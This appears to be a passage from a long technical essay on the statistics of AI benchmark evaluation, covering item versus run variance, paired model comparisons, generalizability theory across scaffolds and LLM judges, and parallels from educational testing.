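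Repeated runs do not reduce the uncertainty from having only 30 questions. For a model that scores about 50% and varies by 6 points between runs, the within-item variance is about 0.11 and the between-item variance about 0.14. The item term, which is the standard error from sampling only 30 questions, is therefore about 7 points. Running each question 64 times gives the model's score on these 30 questions to within about a point, but the standard error for its score on questions of this kind is still about 7 points.

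Hochlehnert and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ten times on each year's questions, and it averaged 52.3% on the 2024 questions and 39.0% on the 2025 questions. Almost all the other models also scored lower on the 2025 questions, so those were probably harder for them. An evaluator could not have predicted the drop by repeating the 2024 questions, however many times they did so.

Run noise also affects rankings on a fixed test. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) compares rankings from one run per question with a ranking from 80. On two years of AIME and another contest, the best single-run ranking method put roughly 7% to 11% of model pairs in the opposite order from the 80-run ranking.

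The computers that run the model can also affect its score. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and found AIME scores up to 8 points apart, even after averaging over runs. Some of that gap is run noise, since the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages would typically differ by about 5 points by chance alone. Repeating the test on one cluster would not remove any real difference between clusters.

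### What changes the balance

Repetition matters more when many items are at the edge of what the model can do, which the average score doesn't show. In the LeetCode data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 53.3% and 54.1%, but Gemini's within-item variance was about twice as large (0.087 against 0.042). Gemini's variance ceiling was 1.53, and Sonnet's was 1.20.

The type of question also affects the balance. In the two BIG-Bench Hard tasks that NIST compared, run-to-run chance mattered less for the word problems about tables than for the questions about invalid arguments. One likely reason is that the argument questions have only two possible answers, "valid" and "invalid". A model that can't follow an argument may still be right on about half its runs, while a guess at a number in a table would nearly always be wrong.

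Task length matters too. Scores on one long task in *SaaS-Bench* ranged from 0 to 0.679, although the software started every run in the same state. Agents are also less consistent when they have more freedom. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found more consistent behaviour on τ-bench, where agents choose from a structured set of actions, than on GAIA, where they search the open web.

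But length increases the variation only if the model has a real chance of success. GPT-5's within-item variance rose from about 0.05 on the easiest level of GAIA to 0.09 on the hardest, according to figures from Mustahsan and colleagues. GPT-4o's fell from about 0.08 to 0.04 because it failed nearly all the hardest questions. GPT-4o's intraclass correlation was low at the hardest level (0.30) because its success rates hardly differed between questions, so even a little run noise made up most of the variance.

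The effect of temperature is less clear. Zhou and colleagues expect within-item variance to approach zero as the temperature does. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that higher temperatures made small models' scores on mathematics less stable but raised their best accuracy. Potatmitis and colleagues, however, found that scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7, and sometimes more, which agrees with the SWE-bench results. An evaluator therefore has to measure run noise at the temperature people will use.

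### Where repetition is worth more

For generalized accuracy, repeating items becomes useful once there are no new items left or new ones are expensive. Zhou and colleagues derive a cost formula for this trade-off. The benefit then depends on the intraclass correlation. Repetition would be almost pointless for Qwen-Turbo on LeetCode, but it could lower the standard error from 4.9 points to 2.7 for GPT-4o on the 26 hardest GAIA questions.

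Repetition is most useful when the evaluator wants to measure benchmark accuracy on a small fixed test, such as when a developer compares two versions of a model on the same AIME paper. Running each question 16 times then cuts the standard error to a quarter of its single-run size.

Rare successes need even more runs. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) treats the AIME problems as fixed and ranks models by their accuracy on them. For most models, 128 runs per problem were enough to establish the reference ranking, but the paper used 4,096 for the 14 models that scored below 1%. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts would, on average, succeed less than once in 128 runs and about 20 times in 4,096.

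## What changes when two models take the same items?

Many evaluations compare two models. Suppose model A scores 50% on this year's exam and model B scores 60% on last year's. B may be better, or last year's questions may have been easier. If both models take the same exam, a difference in question difficulty can't explain the gap, so the same gap is stronger evidence that B is better. Wang uses this example to explain *paired comparison*, which compares two models item by item on the same items. Pairing removes much of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items but leaves the run noise. Repeated runs can therefore help much more with a comparison than with a single model's score.

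### The variance of a difference

Let p_A and p_B be the two models' success rates on an item, and σ²_A and σ²_B their within-item variances. If each model takes its own random set of n items, with r runs per item, the variances of the two scores add up:

Var(difference) = [Var(p_A) + Var(p_B) + (σ²_A + σ²_B)/r] / n.

If both models take the same items, the evaluator can subtract one model's result from the other's on each item and average the n differences. Miller derives the variance for this case. The first two terms shrink by twice the *covariance* of p_A and p_B, a measure of how far the two rates rise and fall together:

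ω² = Var(p_A) + Var(p_B) − 2Cov(p_A, p_B) = Var(p_A − p_B),

Var(paired difference) = [ω² + (σ²_A + σ²_B)/r] / n.

The new quantity, ω², measures how much the gap between the models varies from item to item. If A's success rate is five points higher than B's on every item, ω² is zero, even if the items differ widely in difficulty. The run noise doesn't cancel, because A's noise on an item is independent of B's.

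Suppose two models each have the variances from the earlier 400-run example, 0.175 between items and 0.075 within them, so their summed run noise is 0.15. Suppose also that nearly the same items are difficult for both, so ω² is only 0.01.

| Design | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| Same 100 items, 1 run each | 4.0 points |
| Same 100 items, 10 runs each | 1.6 points |
| Same 1,000 items, 1 run each | 1.3 points |
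| Separate sets of 100 items, 1 run each | 7.1 points |
| Separate sets of 100 items, 10 runs each | 6.0 points |

Running each item ten times instead of once cuts the standard error by 60% in the paired comparison but by only 15% in the unpaired one. More runs per item can reduce the variance of the paired difference by at most a factor of 1 + 0.15/0.01 = 16, compared with 1.43 for either model's own score.

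With 1,000 runs per model, it is still better to use new items rather than repeating old ones, but only slightly (1.3 points against 1.6). The difference is much larger for one model's score (1.6 points against 4.3).

All these figures are for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, so pairing has no item term to cancel and doesn't change the standard error of the difference. On the 100 items, that standard error is 3.9 points with one run and 1.2 with ten.

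With one run per item, the evaluator can do the paired calculation by counting only the items on which the models get different results, a method statisticians call the sign test. If A alone solves W_A items and B alone solves W_B, A's lead in standard errors is about (W_A − W_B)/√(W_A + W_B). In the example, two equally good models would get different results on about 16 of the 100 items. If A alone solved 10 of those and B alone solved 6, A would lead by four points, which is one standard error.

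Anthropic reports that leading models' scores on individual items correlate at 0.3 to 0.7 on popular tests. When two models' scores have equal variances, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to the correlation, here 30% to 70%. In the example, single-run results correlate at 0.68, although the underlying success rates correlate at 0.97. Random variation between runs limits the single-run correlation to at most 0.70, the models' intraclass correlation. Single-run results can therefore correlate only moderately even when nearly the same items are difficult for both models.

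Miller also calculates how repetition affects the smallest difference that a test would detect 80% of the time. With 198 questions, success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' rates, Miller finds that going from one run to ten lowers this detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller uses an ω² of 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the difference from 12.9 to 6.8 points. Repetition therefore helps slightly more than Miller calculates.

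### Measurements across many pairs

How much repetition helps in practice depends on the size of ω². Wang measured ω² in December 2025 with an "all-pairs" method, which applies the paired analysis to every pair of models evaluated on a test. The data are millions of question-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments, including about 1,000 answers per question from each model on MATH500.

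Wang found that with one run per question, the total variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the models' approximate accuracy. Readers can therefore judge a published comparison without the item-level data. On 500 questions at about 50% accuracy, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so a gap smaller than 4.4 points could easily be chance.

The other main finding is that paired prediction noise (the two models' run noise) usually exceeds paired data noise (the part that comes from ω²). On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from run noise, which means less than a quarter of the variance.

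Wang illustrates the benefit with models that solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. In the table, "averaged" means the evaluator averaged enough runs to remove most of the run noise.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
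| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone lowers the threshold by a third, and using both lowers it by two thirds or more. Wang notes that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gave unpaired intervals of about ±7 points on this test, which are too wide to support many of the report's comparisons.

Wang's second example compares two versions of a model, A and B, trained from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model). Wang tracked their scores on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified as training continued, and B scored higher throughout. In an unpaired analysis, A came out ahead on many random redraws of the tasks, so B's lead looked like noise. In the paired analysis, B led by 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. After Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints,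 the lead was 3.5 standard errors.

The formula predicts an improvement of about this size. In this experiment, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about one sixth of the standard error from run noise, so averaging five results should roughly double the lead, measured in standard errors. Because the five results came from different checkpoints, their average describes B's lead over a stretch of training rather than at its end.

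### Cancelling run noise as well

Evaluators can sometimes also cancel part of the run noise by giving both models the same random draws. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) use the same random seed for both models, so that two models with identical token probabilities pick the same token. Two copies of one model would then give identical answers, so a single run per item would show no difference between them. With independent draws, the copies would sometimes disagree by chance.

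In experiments with open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, this coupling needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. The proofs cover single-token answers and, if there are more than two possible answers, require the models to be sufficiently similar. The method requires control over the sampling software, and its basic form also requires the models to share a vocabulary. It is therefore better suited to comparing two versions of an open model than to comparing two companies' models.

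### Why items dominate a score but not a difference

Wang's result is compatible with the finding by Zhou and colleagues that differences between problems make up about three quarters of the variance in a typical model's single-run result. A single model's score is uncertain because items vary in difficulty, while a paired difference is uncertain only to the extent that the gap between the models varies. That gap can be nearly constant even when the items differ greatly in difficulty.

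Wang's published data show both patterns on the same benchmarks. The table gives typical standard errors with one run per task, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | One model's score: total | One model's score: from items | Paired difference: total | Paired difference: from items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| SWE-bench Pro (731 tasks) | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

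On both benchmarks, items account for about two thirds of the variance in one model's score, but only 1% to 3% of the variance in the difference between two models' scores on the same items. On SWE-bench Verified, sampling each item an unlimited number of times would lower the standard error of one model's score from 2.2 points to 1.8, and the standard error of the difference from 1.9 points to 0.22.

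These figures are probably close to the best case. For SWE-bench Verified, they imply that the success rates of a typical pair of models correlate at about 0.99. That is plausible for checkpoints of one model but would be surprising for models from different developers. The figures also ignore the grouping of SWE-bench tasks by software project, and accounting for it would make the standard errors larger.

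Sampling temperature also affects which source of noise is larger. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do, Wang found that run noise dominated the paired comparison at temperature 0.8 and item noise dominated at 0.2, though total noise was about the same. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and could not tell most neighbouring models apart, even with paired comparisons.

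### When the cancellation fails

Pairing helps to the extent that the same items are difficult for both models. Wang attributes the usual agreement between models to similar training data and methods, so the agreement may be weaker for models with different strengths. If the success rates in the worked example were uncorrelated, ω² would be 0.35 instead of 0.01, and the standard error with ten runs would be 6.0 points, the same as with separate items.

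Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, describes this kind of disagreement. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, adds a test-taker's overall ability to an item's easiness to get the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)). *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses an extension that also places AI models and items in a shared space. The distance between a model and an item affects the predicted chance of success, so different items can be difficult for two models of equal overall ability.

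Even under the Rasch model, where items have the same order of difficulty for every model, the gap between two models' success rates varies from item to item. If model B is better than model A by one unit of log-odds, B succeeds 73% of the time on an item that A solves half the time, a gap of 23 points. On an item that A solves 1% of the time, the gap is less than 2 points. Differences in item difficulty therefore cancel most completely when the two models have similar ability.

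Training on the test items can also break the agreement. Wang imagines two models, A and B, that can answer only questions that leaked into their training data. Each of 100 questions leaked to each model with probability one half, and by chance B saw five more than A. B leads by five points no matter how often the evaluator repeats the test, but it is no better on new questions. Here ω² is 0.5 and there is no run noise, so the standard error is 7.1 points with any number of runs. A paired analysis that includes the item term would correctly find no significant difference, while one based only on the spread between runs would show B's lead as certain.

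Developers can also train models for the type of task in a test without using its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt argue that different amounts of such training may explain why one model family seems better than another. The advantage from this training could be similar on every item, which would make ω² small and the lead highly significant. The lead would be real for that type of item, but more runs or more items of the same type would not show whether it extends to other work.

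As with a single model's score, one run per item gives a valid standard error for the paired difference but cannot show how much of that error comes from ω². The same limit applies in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a larger comparison of agents and scaffolds, where the most specific interactions cannot be separated from run noise without repeated runs.

### What an average can hide

Wang recommends averaging over runs for most controlled experiments but describes cases in which average success rate is a poor guide to which model is more useful. Suppose model A solves each question on 60% of runs and model B on 90%. If users can take a majority vote over many answers, both models will be right nearly every time, and B's lead will disappear.

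The order can even reverse when users can check answers reliably, as with formal proofs. Suppose A solves each question on 10% of runs, while B always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. B averages 50% and A averages 10%. But with enough attempts and a reliable checker, A solves every question, while B still solves only half.

Repetition can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. If A's success rate is 60% and B's is 61% on each of 100 true/false questions, one run per question gives a standard error of about 7 points, which is too large to detect the gap. Because the gap is the same on every question, ω² is zero, and enough runs will make B's one-point lead statistically significant, but the evaluator still has to decide whether one point matters.

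## What does generalizability theory add?

The formulas so far account for two sources of uncertainty, the choice of items and random variation between runs. An agent's score also depends on its scaffold and, if a language model grades the answers, on which model is the judge. Adding items or runs does not average out the effect of a scaffold or judge that stays the same throughout. *Generalizability theory*, a branch of educational and psychological statistics, extends the variance decomposition to any number of such sources. Evaluators can also use it to predict how reliable a new design would be before running it.

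The psychologist Lee Cronbach introduced generalizability theory in 1963 with Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser. Classical test theory splits a score into a true score and a single random error. Cronbach and colleagues instead treated a score as one observation from a *universe* of observations, and asked how accurately one can generalize from it to that universe. *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) applied the theory to two sources of variation at once. The standard monograph, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, followed in 1972. Many AI researchers who use the theory also cite Brennan's book *Generalizability Theory* (2001).

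### Objects, facets and universes

The *object of measurement* is whatever the evaluator wants to compare, usually a pupil in a school and here an AI model. A *facet* is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the item, run, judge or scaffold. The *universe of generalization* is the full set of conditions over which the evaluator wants the result to hold, and a model's *universe score* is its average over that set. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory: 1973–1980*, quote the 1972 monograph's description of the universe score as "the person's mean score over all acceptable observations". Generalized accuracy is a universe score whose universe contains all potential items of some class.

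The investigator decides what belongs in the universe. Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory* (1992) gives the example of an investigator who measures writing ability with essay prompts and human raters. This investigator might accept any college instructor with a PhD in English as a rater, while another might want high-school teachers. Both choices are legitimate, but the first investigator's results may be of little interest to the second.

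A *generalizability study* (G study) first estimates how much variance each facet contributes, ideally by testing every model on every item under every condition. A *decision study* (D study) then uses those estimates to project the reliability of other designs. It divides each variance component by the number of conditions the new design averages over.

With human raters, a D study has to balance rater availability against test length. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that when language models both answer and grade, every facet uses model calls. An evaluator can therefore trade off items, prompt variants and repeated runs within a single computing budget. The paper recommends a small pilot study that varies whatever will vary in real use.

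### Relative and absolute coefficients

Suppose several models all take the same n items, r times each. The result of one run is a sum of five parts:

X = μ + m + i + mi + e.

Here μ is the overall mean, m is how much better this model is than the average model, and i is how much easier this item is than the average item. The *model-by-item interaction*, mi, is the success or failure of this model on this item that μ, m and i don't account for, and e is the chance variation in the run.

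Each part except μ has a variance. Averaged over models, a single model's between-item variance, σ²_b, equals σ²_i + σ²_mi, and its within-item variance, σ²_w, equals σ²_e. For a pair of models, the variance of the gap between their success rates, ω², averages 2σ²_mi. The new component is σ²_m, which measures how much the models' universe scores differ.

The *relative coefficient* measures how reliably a design ranks the models:

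Eρ² = σ²_m / [σ²_m + σ²_mi/n + σ²_e/(nr)].

It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often treat 0.8 as an acceptable value. The *absolute coefficient* measures how reliably the design estimates the scores themselves:

Φ = σ²_m / [σ²_m + (σ²_i + σ²_mi)/n + σ²_e/(nr)].

The only difference is the item component, σ²_i. If the evaluator happens to draw ten easy items, every model's score rises by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. But a model that should have scored 55% may score 63% and pass a threshold of 60%. Item difficulty therefore matters when the evaluator compares a score with a fixed standard, but it cancels in a ranking on shared items, as it does in a paired comparison.

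### A projection for 400 runs per model

Suppose a G study gives variance components of 0.02 for models, 0.06 for items, 0.10 for the model-by-item interaction and 0.07 for chance variation between runs. They add up to 0.25, the variance of a pass/fail result with a mean of 50%. The evaluator can make 400 runs per model.

With 10 items and 40 runs each, the interaction contributes 0.10/10 = 0.01 to the relative error and the runs contribute 0.07/400 = 0.000175. The relative coefficient is 0.02/0.030175, or 0.66. The absolute error is larger by 0.06/10 = 0.006, so the absolute coefficient is 0.55.

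| Items × runs per item | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient | Relative coefficient for these items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 40 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 100 × 4 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 400 × 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Nearly all the error in the 10 × 40 plan comes from the items. Unlimited runs on the same ten items would raise the relative coefficient only from 0.663 to 0.667. An evaluator could match the ranking reliability of the 10 × 40 plan by running 17 items once each.

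The last column is for ranking models by benchmark accuracy, where the theory treats items as a *fixed facet*. The evaluator then wants to measure a model's special strength on any of those items, so the model-by-item interaction counts as signal instead of error. For the 10 × 40 plan, the signal becomes 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03, the error is 0.000175, and the coefficient is 0.99.

The coefficients also depend on which models are tested. In the example, the models' universe scores have a standard deviation of 14 points. If it were 4.5 points (σ²_m = 0.002) and the other components stayed the same, the relative coefficient would fall to 0.82 for the 400 × 1 plan and 0.16 for the 10 × 40 plan. But similar models probably also have a smaller interaction, which would offset part of the fall.

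A G study needs at least two runs per model and item to separate the model-by-item interaction from run noise. With only one run, it would combine them into a single component of 0.17, which is enough only for projecting other designs with one run per item.

### Scaffolds

The example tacitly assumes that all the models ran in one scaffold, so the model component of 0.02 includes any advantage a model gets from suiting that scaffold. Suppose this *model-by-scaffold interaction* accounts for 0.008 of the 0.02, and only the other 0.012 would persist across scaffolds. The 400 × 1 plan then has a coefficient of 0.59 instead of 0.98 for ranking the models in general, and adding items or runs could not raise it above 0.012/0.020 = 0.60. Running 100 of the 400 items in each of four scaffolds would raise the coefficient to 0.83 with the same number of runs.

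In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues measured this problem on 22 agent benchmarks. Their main data are 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They count different reasoning-effort settings of one model as separate models. The other 13 benchmarks, from the Harbor-Index collection, serve as a check on the pooled results.

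On the nine main benchmarks, the relative coefficient ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking systems (combinations of a model and a scaffold) and from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the underlying models. The coefficients differ because an advantage that comes from the scaffold counts as signal when ranking systems but as error when ranking models. The table gives results for five of the benchmarks.

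| Benchmark | Tasks | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results) | 45 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (programming) | 50 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GAIA (questions that need tools) | 165 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Online-Mind2Web (tasks on live websites) | 300 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

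The last column assumes infinitely many similar tasks with the same scaffolds. The largest gain among the nine benchmarks is 0.097, for τ-bench Airline. Online-Mind2Web has six times as many tasks as τ-bench Airline but ranks models much less reliably, because the ranking depends heavily on the scaffold.

Scaffolds also affect which tasks a model solves. In the pooled data, there was an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varied more with the scaffold than with the model. A model can therefore get similar total scores with two scaffolds while solving different tasks with each.

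These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, typically a general-purpose one and one built for that benchmark. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between the model rankings from two scaffolds was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. The coefficients refer to differences in log-odds rather than percentage scores, so they aren't directly comparable with the worked example.

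Benchmarks are another facet. Some models do unusually well on a particular benchmark, and adding tasks from that benchmark does not average this out, just as more runs do not average out a model's unusual strength on one item. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the coefficient for ranking models from about 0.44 to 0.75. This also takes fewer tasks than running every benchmark in full.

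The results were worse for absolute scores. On several of the nine benchmarks, the absolute coefficient stayed near zero as the projected number of tasks grew, because scaffolds shift the scores of all models together. Hardy and colleagues conclude that these data cannot support reliable absolute scores for models. This is a problem for any policy that attaches consequences to a model's passing a fixed score without specifying the scaffold.

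### Judges and question formats

When a language model grades open-ended answers, the judge is also a facet. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand collected about 350,000 judgments. Nine judges each scored 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) three times per item on a scale from 0 to 5. The items came from three public benchmarks of open-ended requests and a fourth set that Anand built from items on which systems' scores differed widely.

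Some judges consistently favour some systems, and this *system-by-judge interaction*, σ²_sj, doesn't shrink as the evaluator adds items. With a single judge and unlimited items, the relative coefficient therefore approaches a ceiling of

σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj),

where σ²_s is the variance between systems. The height of the ceiling depends on which judges belong to the universe. Three of the nine were there as tests: a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one, and a copy of another judge from a different provider. Anand treats the remaining six, all current models, as the panel a practitioner would realistically choose.

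| Items from | Single-judge ceiling, all nine judges | Single-judge ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 (all nine / six current) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 / 3 |
| Anand's selected set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 / 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 / 1 |

The last column assumes 30 items and three runs per judgment. None of the four ceilings reaches 0.8 when the universe includes all nine judges, but three do when it includes only the six current ones. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the evaluator also states which judges the universe includes.

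The scoring instructions also matter. When Anand switched MT-Bench from the general 0–5 instructions to its own template, which has a 1–10 scale and reference answers for some questions, the ceiling on matched data rose from 0.623 to 0.798 and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3.

The ceiling rose almost to 1 when the judges compared two answers instead of scoring one. In this smaller experiment, four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline on 24 items, in both orders of presentation. The ceiling was 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1). Without the 2023 models, it was 0.954 or 0.974, depending on the order.

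The systems' win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, which makes σ²_s large compared with any error and so raises the coefficient. But one judge may still be unable to separate similar systems. Based on the same variance components, a single judge with unlimited items could not reliably detect a difference in win rate of less than about 9 points, which is more than the median improvement of 7 points in 53 published comparisons that Anand collected. Pairwise scoring also introduced a bias, because a system won 8.6 points more often when the judge saw its answer first. Evaluators have to balance the order of the answers to remove this bias.

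Anand also ran into the caching problem that Zhou and colleagues warn about. At first, the software that connected to the judges returned a stored copy of the first answer for 99.8% of the repeated judgments. Anand discovered this from the responses' ID numbers.

Judges can also give reliable scores that are wrong. Anand tested judges on article summaries that human experts had rated. Going from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised the relative coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but agreement with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones).

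The way a question is asked can have a similar effect. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, measured AI models' preferences over 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or loss of memory, using five kinds of prompt with five runs each. The coefficient for generalizing a model's ranking of the outcomes to other kinds of prompt was 0.35. Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 kinds of prompt, while unlimited runs with the original five kinds would raise the coefficient only to about 0.41. These figures cover five of the eight models tested, because the other three gave too few usable answers.

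### How precise are the coefficients?

A coefficient is an estimate, and it can be imprecise even with many runs. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user and unnecessary refusals. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored responses in total. The coefficient for ranking models by a combined safety score was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88.

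The interval is so wide because the calculation compares only five models, after Gringras left out one with missing data. Five models are too few to estimate precisely how much models in general differ, even if the evaluator knew each model's universe score exactly. If those scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for σ²_m would still run from about 0.4 to 8 times its estimate, and more items, runs or scaffolds could not narrow it further.

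The estimate also changed with the analysis. It was 0.58 without the flattery benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include the sixth model, and 0.00 on the data before Gringras excluded faulty records. The interval around each estimate included zero. The model-by-benchmark interaction was the largest source of variance, at 59%, so a model's rank depended mostly on which kind of safety the benchmark tested. Gringras projects a coefficient of 0.51 for a study with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, and concludes that a single combined score is too uncertain a basis for deciding whether to release a model.

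Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of variance components the "Achilles heel" of the theory, and note that every theory that involves sampling has this problem. They expect estimates of the universe-score variance to be less stable than estimates of the error components. Anand's data show the same pattern. The interval for the variance between the 42 systems was wider than the estimate, while the smallest detectable difference between two systems was known to within about 7%. Anand therefore reports the detectable difference as the main result.

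An evaluator who tests only one model cannot compute a generalizability coefficient, because estimating the variance between models, σ²_m, takes more than one model. The standard error for generalized accuracy can still be computed, since it doesn't depend on σ²_m. For a single model, the theory adds further terms to include in that standard error, such as those for scaffolds and judges.

### Benchmark items are not a random sample

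Dividing a variance component by n is correct if the evaluator drew the n items independently and at random from the universe. The result in the 1963 paper by Cronbach and colleagues depends on this condition. Test writers seldom choose items this way, and the standard error does not include any bias in their choices. For a universe such as all programming tasks, no list exists from which they could draw at random.

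Harbor-Index, for example, contains 82 tasks that its developers selected from more than 6,000 candidates by difficulty and quality. Hardy and colleagues suspect that this selection partly explains why their reliability estimates fell when they kept only benchmarks with four or more tasks. Anand selected items that separated systems well in a trial, and says they don't represent any distribution of tasks. Other facets have the same problem. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, treat three prompting methods as a sample from all commonly used methods, although they are familiar types rather than a random draw.

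One reply is to define the universe by the process that produces the items. Hardy and colleagues treat tasks as draws from each benchmark's process of construction and grading. The AIME results allow a rough test. With an item term of about 7 points for each year's exam, the difference between two years should have a standard error of about 10 points. The 13-point drop that Hochlehnert and colleagues found from 2024 to 2025 is therefore unremarkable if both exams are random draws from one process.

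This reply works, but it narrows the claim. The standard error now describes the uncertainty about how the model would do on the next AIME paper, or on more tasks from the same benchmark team. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that whether those tasks resemble the work people care about is a separate question.

Another option is to choose a universe that can be sampled at random. Anand drew items at random from the three public benchmarks, so the inference from the sample to each full benchmark does not rely on an imaginary population. That inference does not extend to requests outside the benchmark.

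Evaluators can also test whether results carry over to other benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues compared their estimates of model ability with results on four other agent benchmarks. The average rank agreement (Kendall's τ) was 0.79 for their estimates and 0.46 for the models' simple average scores. Each comparison used only 6 to 20 models, and the difference was not statistically significant on any of the four benchmarks, so the evidence is encouraging but weak.

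The objection that no set of items is a random sample can justify repeating a few items only if the report makes no claim about other items. An evaluator can then measure benchmark accuracy precisely without trying to generalize to the wider universe. If the report does make claims about other items, ten hand-picked items have the same selection problem as 400, and a much larger item term as well.

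Given this objection, the formula is mainly useful for setting a probable lower limit on the error in generalizing to a wider class of tasks, because random sampling is usually a favourable assumption. An exception is a test with items deliberately spread across all parts of the subject, which can represent it better than a random sample. Low coefficients are therefore more trustworthy than high ones. If ten items could not rank models reliably even as a random sample, careless selection is unlikely to have made them better. A coefficient of 0.98 from 400 items supports a claim about the wider class only if there are good reasons to think the items cover it.

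## What have education and psychology learned from the same choice?

Examiners have long had to decide how many questions to set, and experimental psychologists have had to decide how many words or pictures to show each participant. Research in both fields has repeatedly found that using too few items limits what a test or experiment can show, no matter how many people take part or how often they repeat it. But psychologists in one tradition test a handful of people on thousands of trials each, and their work has produced some of the field's most durable results.

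### Test length and reliability

*Classical test theory* treats a score as the sum of a true score and a random error. A test's *reliability*, R, is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. It equals the correlation between two parallel tests, which measure the same true scores with independent errors of equal variance.

In 1910, Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula for how reliability grows with length. If a tester makes a test k times as long, its reliability becomes

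R_k = kR / [1 + (k − 1)R].

Adding up k parallel parts multiplies everyone's true score by k, which multiplies the variance of the true scores by k². The errors are independent and partly cancel, so their variance grows only by a factor of k. A ten-item test with a reliability of 0.5 therefore reaches 0.8 when lengthened to 40 items.

The formula assumes that the added items are new. Part of the error in a test score comes from which questions happened to be chosen, and repeating the same questions doesn't reduce that part. With the variance components from the earlier example (0.02 for models, 0.10 for the model-by-item interaction and 0.07 for chance between runs), ten items run once each rank the models with a reliability of 0.54. Adding 30 new items raises this to 0.82, as the formula predicts. Running the original ten items four times each takes the same number of runs but raises it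 only to 0.63.

An evaluator can also apply the formula to the correlation between two runs of the same ten items, which is 0.81 in this example. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.94 for four runs. That is correct for ranking models on those ten items but far too high for ranking them on other items, because a model's luck in which items were chosen is the same in every run and so is included in its true score.

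### Hands-on tasks in schools and the military

Around 1990, several American states were experimenting with exams in which pupils carried out practical tasks. Such tasks take much longer than multiple-choice questions, so an exam has room for only a few. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) found in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* that the choice of tasks was a much larger problem than disagreement between raters, which many people had worried about.

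In one study, 26 pupils did two science tasks in May and again in October. One task was to find out which of three paper towels absorbed the most water, and the other was to test whether sow bugs preferred damp or dry surroundings, and light or dark ones. Two raters scored the pupils' notebooks, and differences between the raters accounted for almost none of the variance in scores. Consistent differences between pupils made up only 4%. The person-by-task interaction made up 32%, which means that some pupils were consistently better at one task than the other. Another 59% came from the three-way interaction of person, task and occasion, because many pupils' relative success on the two tasks changed between May and October.

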